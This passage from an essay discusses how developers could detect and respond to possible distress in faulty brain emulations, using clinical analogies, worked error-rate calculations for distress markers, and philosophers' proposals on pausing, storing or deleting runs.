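Anders Sandberg is one of the few people to have published on this problem. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2016) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. Sandberg, then a computational neuroscientist at the University of Oxford, said in an interview for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* that an emulated animal should be treated like the real one unless there is evidence against doing so. He gave two examples of such evidence. If the emulation's electrical activity did not look like the real animal's, the simulation would not be close at all. If it resembled an epileptic seizure, there would probably be no consciousness either, "but now we are getting closer to something that might be worrisome".

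A faulty run that resembles delirium or a fearful seizure seems more worrying than one that resembles nothing a brain does. Real brains enter both of those states, and people have been terrified in them.

His conclusions about consciousness are less secure. An emulation in a seizure-like state might be unconscious if the state resembles a convulsion, but Saouda's patient talked throughout his episode. Whether the emulation was conscious would depend on which parts of its brain were involved, and the epilepsy studies do not give a simple rule for that. How much an emulation's activity differs from the real animal's is also a matter of degree. A delirious person's EEG is clearly different from their normal one, yet they may be conscious and convinced that the nurses are murderers.

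No patient can report what it is like to have activity far outside anything a living brain produces. Sandberg's example is plausible for such activity, but it rests on a lack of evidence for consciousness, which isn't the same as evidence of its absence. He also suggested in the interview that software might experience something worse than suffering as we know it, in which case very unfamiliar activity would not be reassuring.

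Sandberg was asked only what would count against consciousness, so the remark was not meant to cover distress in an emulation that is working correctly. A developer who used it as a test for suffering would wrongly conclude that a faithful but terrified emulation was not suffering.

### A sequence of checks

No single check can tell the four cases apart, but doing several in sequence would narrow the possibilities. The table gives a possible order, starting with the check that needs no extra runs.

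| Check | Clinical precedent | Status for emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the run with the donor's recordings | Comparing a patient's answers in the scanner with the same patient's earlier scans | Comparison with recordings is a published test of fidelity; using it to look for distress is an inference |
| Apply the marker when there is nothing for it to detect | Analysing recordings in which nobody gave a command | Inference |
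| Apply the marker to a scrambled network with matched firing rates | Testing EEG measures on awake but paralysed volunteers | Inference |
| Block the simulated pain pathways | Scoring pain before and after a painkiller | Published as a way to prevent suffering; using it as a test is an inference |
| Ask the emulation | Yes-or-no questions in a scanner | Published proposal |

Comparing an emulation with its donor mainly detects malfunction. It could also indicate distress if the run resembled a recording of the donor in pain. The check fails if a faithful emulation is frightened, because the donor's recordings would not include terror. It can also fail if the recordings are too coarse, as the scalp EEG was during the seconds when Saouda's patient was already calling for help.

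The next check estimates how often the marker gives a false alarm, much as recordings made without commands did for command-following tests. As a related control, patients in the study of young adults under anaesthesia also heard a nonsense statement. Thirteen moved a hand only after the real command, but four moved it only after the nonsense.

In a control run for a distress marker, developers would leave out anything harmful or frightening. This control is weaker than the one for commands, where any positive result must be wrong if nobody gave a command. A fearful seizure needs no outside cause, so an alarm during the control run could be false or the first sign of real distress. Developers could avoid this ambiguity by testing the analysis on white noise, which exposed one faulty EEG method, but this would not reveal errors that occur only with brain-like signals.

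To make a scrambled network, developers would rewire the emulation at random and then adjust it until each neuron fired as often on average as before. If the marker raised as many alarms for the scrambled network, it would be responding to the amount of activity and not to how the brain is organised. Halder and colleagues used similar logic when they removed muscle activity and left awareness intact. The check assumes that the scrambled network feels nothing, which nobody could confirm. Halder's team had the same difficulty with their six sedated volunteers, who remembered nothing, because propofol also prevents people from forming memories. Even if the marker raised no alarms for the scrambled network, it might still respond to joy as readily as to pain.

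Blocking pain pathways tests whether signals from them are driving the marker. Sandberg has proposed protecting emulated animals by giving them virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems (Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*). Using pain blocking as a test has a precedent in newborns, whose reactions to harmful stimuli weakened when doctors gave them anaesthesia and pain relief (*New techniques, new challenges*).

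Pseudobulbar affect shows how this check can mislead. A combination of dextromethorphan and quinidine roughly halves the number of crying or laughing episodes by restoring control over expression, without treating mood. Anyone who took the crying for misery would think the drug had relieved it. Developers could also mistake real distress for a fault. If the emulation was distressed because it couldn't move, blocking pain would leave the distress marker active, and they might conclude that the marker was faulty. Even distress that begins in pain pathways may depend on more than the sensation, as suggested by pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain but aren't bothered by it.

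However, a drug response can provide some information about feeling. Dawkins and colleagues cite earlier work on catatonia in which patients who reported intense emotions were more likely to improve on lorazepam, which reduces anxiety. The earlier researchers could interpret the drug's effect because they could compare it with what patients later said.

The most direct check is to ask the emulation. Sandberg told Live Science that reasoning alone will probably not settle whether software can suffer, and that people may have to build an emulated human and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. Developers would need to ask both during a run and after it, because patients in the clinical cases differed in when they could describe their fear. Saouda's patient could describe his only while it lasted. Tietgen's patients could describe theirs afterwards, though 34 of the 77 remembered the delirium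 as shorter than their records showed, and three remembered it as longer.

Developers would also have to ask an emulation directly about distress instead of waiting for a complaint, because someone with akinetic mutism may answer questions but never volunteer anything. If the emulation could not answer at all, developers might save its state, repair the fault, continue from the same point and ask what it remembered. This approach is an inference from interviews with patients after delirium. If the emulation remembered no distress, that would mean little unless it had been able to form memories during the faulty period. Developers could test this by presenting a word or a sound during that period and asking about it after the repair.

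### What one or two alarms are worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of test runs contain distress, and that a marker has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. In 1,000 runs, the marker would detect 80 of the 100 that contain distress and raise a false alarm in 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 alarms would be correct, so a run that triggers an alarm would have a 31% chance of containing distress.

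The marker raised no alarm in 740 runs. Each of these has only a 2.7% chance of being distressed, but together they include the 20 distressed runs that the marker missed, a fifth of all the distressed runs.

A second marker of the same quality helps if its errors are independent of the first's. The table shows what would happen in the same 1,000 runs.

| Result | Runs with distress | Runs without distress | Chance of distress |
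|---|---|---|---|
| Both markers raise an alarm | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Only one does | 32 | 288 | 10% |
| Neither does | 4 | 576 | 0.7% |

If both markers raise an alarm, the chance of distress rises to 64%. If only one does, the chance returns to 10%, the same as before testing. Acting only when both markers raise an alarm would miss 36 distressed runs. Acting on any alarm would miss only four, but it would flag 420 runs, 324 of them wrongly.

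If the two markers always err together, the second adds nothing. Both raise an alarm in the same 260 runs, the chance of distress in those runs stays at 31%, and the same 20 distressed runs go unnoticed. Real markers would probably fall between this case and full independence. If the second repeated the first in half the runs and was independent in the other half, two alarms would mean a 40% chance of distress.

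Shared errors are common in the clinical examples. During an episode of pseudobulbar affect, a facial score and a measure of tears or flushing would both indicate sadness, because the same loss of control causes both. In Halder's awake but paralysed volunteers, four EEG measures correctly indicated awareness in only 0, 1, 3 and 4% of the pieces of the recording. All four were sensitive to the missing muscle activity, so their agreement might have made an observer wrongly confident that the volunteers were unaware. For an emulation, two markers computed from the same simulated EEG could also share an error. A marker based on brain activity and an answer to a question would be a better pair, because they are less likely to share one.

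The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of runs contain distress. A single alarm would mean a 4% chance of distress if only 1% of runs contained it, and an 80% chance if half did.

### Why the error rates need a trusted report

Developers would need runs known to contain distress to measure a marker's sensitivity, and runs known to contain none to measure its false-positive rate. Researchers can assemble equivalent groups of people by asking them whether they are in distress. With emulations that cannot answer, developers would know only how often the marker indicated distress.

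In the example, the marker raises an alarm in 26% of runs. This could happen if no run contained distress and the false-call rate were 26%, or if every run contained distress and the marker detected it in only about a quarter of them. More runs would make the 26% more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

Developers could try to create known cases of distress by stimulating the simulated pain nerves and counting those runs as distressed. But as with nail pressure and the pain scales, this would measure how well the marker detects the stimulus, not whether the emulation felt it. The unstimulated runs used for comparison might also contain distress from another cause.

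Latent class analysis, a statistical method, can also estimate error rates without knowing the true answers. Three markers can produce eight patterns of alarm and no alarm, and the frequencies of these patterns are enough to solve for each marker's sensitivity and false-call rate and the share of positive runs. But the basic method assumes that the markers' errors are independent, and developers would not know whether they are. It also sorts runs into two groups without identifying what distinguishes them. The groups might be distressed and calm, or very active and less active.

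Once an emulation had answered enough checkable questions correctly for developers to trust its reports, they could label at least some runs by what it reported about its own state and count how often the marker agreed. Those rates would apply only to emulations working well enough to answer, and the marker might perform differently in one too faulty to respond.

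## What to do when the markers do not settle it

Doctors often cannot tell whether an unresponsive patient is aware or in pain, but they must still decide whether to give a painkiller, what to tell the family and how long to continue treatment. Developers would face similar decisions if an emulation that could not answer showed a possible sign of distress. Nobody has had to make those decisions yet, though several philosophers have proposed rules for them.

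### What clinical guidelines recommend

Professional bodies disagree about when doctors should use scans and EEG to look for hidden awareness. The table summarises three guidelines, as compared in *The importance of instrumental assessment in disorders of consciousness*.

| Guideline | To detect awareness | To predict recovery |
|---|---|---|
| American Academy of Neurology, 2018 | Weak recommendation for functional imaging and electrical tests when the bedside examination is ambiguous or something may be distorting it | Moderate recommendation for MRI and SPECT (a scan of blood flow) |
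| European Academy of Neurology, 2020 | Strong recommendation for visual reading of a standard EEG, weak for other scans and electrical tests | None |
| Royal College of Physicians, UK | Not in routine care, only if the result would change treatment | The same |

Hawkins writes that many professional societies now recommend routine testing for cognitive motor dissociation. That seems too strong, since one of the two sources Hawkins cites, the European guideline, recommends command-following tests only weakly, which means roughly that doctors may use them, not that they should.

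The guidelines are understandably cautious. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, only a handful of research institutions used functional imaging to look for covert awareness, and most patients diagnosed as vegetative showed no response. Patients who show no response may still be aware, because the tests also miss most patients who visibly follow commands. Doctors therefore need a default for patients whose awareness they can neither confirm nor rule out.

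### Presuming consciousness

Hawkins argues that doctors should presume consciousness whatever the scan shows. Hawkins draws on the philosopher Matthew Braddock's idea of "precautionary personhood", which is that we should assume a patient is conscious when we are unsure, because denying personhood to a conscious person is a worse mistake than granting it to an unconscious one. Hawkins also cites Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) to argue that neuroscience is too young for us to declare a whole group of patients incapable of pain on the basis of a yes-or-no diagnosis.

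This means considering painkillers for every patient with a disorder of consciousness, including those who fail a command-following test. Doctors call this empirical analgesia because they treat pain without confirming it. Hawkins adds that painkillers are not enough, since a patient may be frightened or in despair and unable to seek distraction. Comfortable surroundings, music and relatives' voices might help even a patient who cannot do any mental task. Some studies have found more brain activity, and sometimes better recovery, in patients who heard familiar voices or stories from their own lives, so treating patients as conscious may itself help them.

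A simple calculation shows how far the argument reaches. If *p* is the chance that the patient is in pain, *H* the harm that treatment would prevent, and *C* the harm done by the treatment itself, then treating is better when

p × H > C

If untreated pain would be ten times as bad as the side effects of a dose, treatment makes sense whenever the chance of pain is above 10%. A mild painkiller meets this condition easily. Deep sedation has much worse side effects, so justifying it takes stronger evidence of distress or the prospect of more severe distress.

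### What the presumption costs

The most direct drawback of precautionary treatment is that opioids and sedatives can make a patient less alert, which interferes with rehabilitation and may hide signs of recovery. A patient sedated as a precaution might fail the test that would have revealed awareness. Hawkins recommends weighing pain relief against alertness and reviewing the decision over time. Where the likely source of pain allows it, doctors could start with a drug that hardly sedates, such as paracetamol.

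Presuming consciousness can also give families false hope. Even among patients with cognitive motor dissociation, who do better on average, about 60% do not recover partial independence, according to figures cited by Hawkins. Between 15 and 30% never regain consciousness, which presumably means they never show it at the bedside. Some relatives are distressed to learn that the patient may be conscious and suffering, while others find their time with the patient more meaningful.

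Presuming that a patient is conscious may also prolong treatment. In 1976, the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the removal of Karen Ann Quinlan's ventilator after a neurologist testified that she had lost her "cognitive sapient" state. Doctors who make this presumption cannot use that argument. But her parents had asked for the removal because they feared she was suffering, and that reason is stronger if a patient may be conscious. The presumption therefore does not require treatment to continue indefinitely. Relatives still have to consider what the patient said before the injury or would have wanted.

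### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Sandberg's principle of analogy sets a similar default for emulations. Because nobody can prove whether software suffers, he recommends assuming that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treating it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). By this principle, if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, we should treat pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse as cruel too, because the emulated mouse might feel it.

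Besides blocking pain, he says human emulations should have strict privacy protection, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware could help stop people from copying or altering emulations. He told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of".

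The principle is harder to apply to a faulty run than to a good one, because a faulty emulation may have no counterpart in the healthy donor. Developers would then have to compare it with a patient with similar brain damage, if there is one. We can infer from the clinical argument that when no close comparison exists, developers should presume that the emulation may be in distress, as Hawkins does with patients.

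### One alarm and no answer

Suppose an emulation of a human brain, without a body, has run for ten seconds of its own time. A marker indicates possible distress, and the emulation does not answer questions. The developers could let the run continue, pause it, store its state with no date for resuming, or delete it. None of the published proposals discusses this exact case, so applying them here requires inference.

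With the invented error rates used earlier, one alarm means a 31% chance of distress, assuming that a program can feel anything at all. For someone who gives that assumption a 40% chance, the chance of distress in a run is only 4% before testing and 14% after an alarm. By the calculation above, stopping would be worthwhile for someone who accepts the assumption if the distress were a little over three times as bad as stopping, and for the more sceptical person if it were seven times as bad. Terror or severe pain is much worse than a delay to a laboratory's work, so even the more sceptical person has good reason to pause.

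Sandberg's principle leads to the same answer. A doctor who suspected a patient was in severe pain would not ignore it to finish a measurement.

Developers can pause an emulation by stopping every process at once and saving its exact state. Doctors have no such option with a patient. To relieve severe distress quickly, they usually have to give drugs that also change how the brain works and may slow breathing or hide signs of recovery. If experience depends on the emulation's activity, the emulation feels nothing while paused, and developers can spend months studying the recording without its condition getting worse.

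But a pause only postpones any distress, because the computation resumes from where it stopped. An emulation paused in terror would resume in terror and notice no gap. Developers would have to change something before resuming, perhaps by repairing the fault, blocking the simulated pain pathways or supplying calming sounds to an emulation that had been receiving no input. They should also avoid replaying the same ten seconds to collect more evidence, since each replay could repeat the distress.

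### Who should decide

Developers have an interest in finishing their experiment, which makes them poor judges of when to stop it. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) argues that emulations' vulnerability to the people who control them is more a matter of designing institutions than of individual ethics. It starts from a definition on which someone is extremely vulnerable if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it from only one other party, who is free to refuse. Emulations fit this definition well, since anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter them. Small children are similarly dependent, but an emulation could have an adult's mind and remain dependent for its whole existence.

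Chomanski illustrates the point with a man named Balthasar. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child who will probably have a decent life, but the child will carry a device that lets Balthasar change their personality and mood, or kill them. Accepting would be permissible if everyone were perfectly just, but wrong if everyone enjoyed cruelty. With ordinary people, it depends on what stops Balthasar from abusing the device. For emulations, Chomanski considers licences for developers, monitoring, and punishment for abuse, but points out that the officials in charge would be as selfish and ignorant as anyone else. He finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect study participants.

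Chomanski's preferred solution is competition. Emulations could earn money and pay agencies to protect them, switching to another agency if the first did badly. This would not help our silent emulation, which can neither earn money nor choose an agency. Chomanski recognises a similar problem with emulated animals, and suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. That suits a silent emulation better, but it would work only if somebody outside the laboratory learned about the alarm.

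A simpler safeguard, inferred from clinical practice, would be for the donor to appoint a representative before the brain scan. The representative would receive every alarm and could order a pause, much as relatives make decisions for an unresponsive patient. Chomanski suggests something similar in a footnote, saying that people could arrange protection before being emulated if the emulation would be the same person.

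Some outside check seems necessary, because researchers may not think about the issue at all. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) mentions a 2024 study that simulated brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. The study includes a passing remark that virtual interventions, unlike those on living people, have no limitations. There is no reason to think this simulation suffered, but the same attitude would be dangerous with a more faithful simulation.

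### Metzinger's moratorium

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would not have allowed the run to start. He proposes a global ban, initially until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. During the ban, researchers would study what suffering is and how to prevent it. He worries mainly that artificial minds could one day far outnumber all the biological minds that have ever existed, and that if they suffered, the process might be impossible to reverse.

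Metzinger thinks suffering has four necessary conditions. The system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and have negative states that it experiences as its own. It must also experience those states as simply real, unable to recognise them as representations that its own mind produces. If he is right, engineers could prevent suffering by reliably preventing any one of these. This offers little help with human emulations, because they are meant to copy a human brain faithfully, and such a copy would presumably meet all four conditions if it could feel anything.

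Metzinger has also compared the first conscious machines to infants with severe intellectual disabilities. Gizmodo quotes him as arguing that such machines would have all kinds of deficits, would feel them, and would have no representatives on any ethics committee. This description fits a faulty emulation better than most other software.

Under a ban, the developers would have to stop the run with one alarm immediately and not start another. The ban would not cover what they should do with the state they had already saved.

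Chomanski objects that a complete ban would give up any benefits of the work and could push it onto a black market. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, describes another dilemma for research on organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Researchers might have to create organoids that suffer to find out when suffering begins, but if they avoid this, they may go on causing suffering without knowing it. McKeown concludes that medical research on organoids should continue because the likely benefit to patients outweighs the risk.

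McKeown's conclusion is less convincing for human emulations. It depends partly on organoids being very different from a person, with no body and few of a person's experiences. A human emulation is supposed to reproduce a person's brain, so the conclusion becomes harder to defend on these grounds as emulations improve.

### Virtual animals instead of real ones

Another objection is that precaution could delay research that would spare laboratory animals. If scientists could test a drug on an emulated mouse, they might need fewer living ones. This objection is serious against a complete ban but weak against Sandberg's principle, which would still allow experiments on emulated mice under the same rules as experiments on real mice. Under the Three Rs, a well-known set of such rules, researchers should replace animals where possible, reduce the number they use, and refine their methods to cause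 less suffering.

The promised reduction in animal suffering is also uncertain. Replacing a living mouse with an emulation that can feel as much pain would reduce suffering only if developers could block the pain or get the same information from fewer experiments. Bradley and Saad point out that building the emulation may also require painful experiments on living animals.

### Deleting a run

Bradley and Saad imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company improves her by trial and error, deleting many versions of her along the way. Her processing is barely coherent at first and later resembles a dream or psychosis. She thinks clearly only after the equivalent of millions of years.

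Bradley and Saad argue that deleting the early versions plausibly destroys many distinct persons. The company cannot claim self-defence, because those versions threaten nobody. They think its most promising defence is that the versions were so badly off that continuing to exist would have been worse for them than deletion. One alarm does not show that this is true of our emulation, particularly if the developers might be able to repair it.

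The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests a more permissive rule in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Deleting an emulation while other copies exist is at worst like damaging property, because someone can restore it from a backup, but deleting the last copy should count as murder, because society would lose a unique store of knowledge and experiences. By this rule, developers who had kept a copy from just before the run could probably delete the faulty one. But Aaronson deliberately does not base the rule on what the emulation experiences, so it does not cover what we owe to one in distress.

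Sandberg's view lies between these. He told Live Science that death is bad partly because it may involve suffering and partly because it irreversibly ends experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup would lose only the memories formed since the backup, which he calls a partial death. Philosophers have not settled whether the restored copy is the same individual. If it is, deleting our run would erase ten seconds of its memory, but if each run is a separate individual, deletion would end that individual's existence.

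While this remains open, storage is preferable to deletion in one practical respect, because deletion irreversibly destroys the only state that developers could repair and later question about what it remembered. But storage also carries a risk of theft. Sandberg worries about people illicitly copying emulations, and a thief could run a stolen state repeatedly. If that state contains agony, the theft could cause far more suffering than the original run. Developers who cannot keep a saved state secure therefore have an argument for deleting it, although this is an inference from Sandberg's concern about copying.

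### Stored patients without a cure

Sandberg himself raises a difficulty with keeping faulty emulations. If we may not end the life of a human in some condition, by analogy we may not end an emulation in the same condition. BioEdge quotes his warning that this could leave many emulation "patients" using up resources without "any realistic chance of a 'cure'". Bradley and Saad also ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys the backups.

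Storing an emulation costs much less than keeping it running. A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, so recording each with, say, four bytes would take about 400 terabytes. A more detailed emulation would need more, but saved states of the same emulation would share much of their data. Unlike a patient, whose body may deteriorate over time, a stored emulation does not age, so it could wait decades for a better method of repair.

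This answers the objection about cost but not the one about prospects. If nobody ever resumes a stored emulation, the result for it is the same as deletion. Developers could limit the problem most easily by running only as many emulations as they can afford to store and review, and by setting aside the money before they start. Sandberg told Live Science that it is uncertain whether researchers may store a damaged emulation while they try to make a better one, so this rule is an inference and not his proposal.

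### What blocking pain can hide

If developers block simulated pain pathways from the start as a precaution, they cannot find out whether a marker responds to pain. They also make the emulation less faithful to the donor. Bradley and Saad add that an emulation developed without a working pain system might function badly, which could harm it in another way.

Losing this evidence is usually acceptable. With pain blocked, developers can still check memory, language and most brain activity, and the emulation can still say whether it is frightened. Doctors accept a similar loss when they give a painkiller before confirming that a patient is in pain.

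The more serious problem is distress that doesn't depend on pain pathways, which a painkiller would not relieve. For example, an emulation might panic because it cannot move, see or hear. Bradley and Saad also doubt that developers could prevent suffering by monitoring for brain states known to be painful in humans, since an early emulation may spend much of its time in states that no human brain enters. They point out that a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, whether or not this prevents the suffering itself. Pain blocking could make this worse if it removed the signs of suffering and the developers then stopped looking for it.

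### Using painful stimuli to test a marker

Developers might want to cause pain on purpose to test whether a marker detects it. Researchers already do this with people, for example by heating a volunteer's arm or pressing on a patient's fingernail. Volunteers can agree beforehand and stop the experiment. For those who can't agree, researchers can sometimes study a painful procedure that is medically necessary anyway, such as the heel pricks in Slater's trial with newborns, but emulations have no medical need for such procedures.

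In a talk described in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), Sandberg suggests that an experiment too painful for an animal may also be too painful for its emulation. Olsson, Nicol and colleagues argue in *From Unpleasant to Unbearable* that animal research needs an upper limit on pain and other suffering. By analogy, a laboratory should not inflict agony on an emulation just to get a strong enough signal from the marker.

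The donor's consent would not settle the matter, because the emulation would feel the pain and might count as a different person. If the emulation cannot answer, it cannot give its own consent either. Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation could volunteer for a very painful experiment, knowing that a backup would replace it afterwards. Bradley and Saad note that we demand stronger evidence of informed consent when a procedure mainly benefits someone else, as when a person donates a kidney to a stranger.

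The possible harm to a silent emulation is also hard to justify because, as with nail pressure in patients, the test would show only that the marker responds to the stimulus. It would be much better to test an emulation that can answer questions, understands the purpose of the test and can stop the stimulus at any time. Developers could start with a simulation of mild heat that the donor had once rated, and compare the marker with the emulation's own rating.
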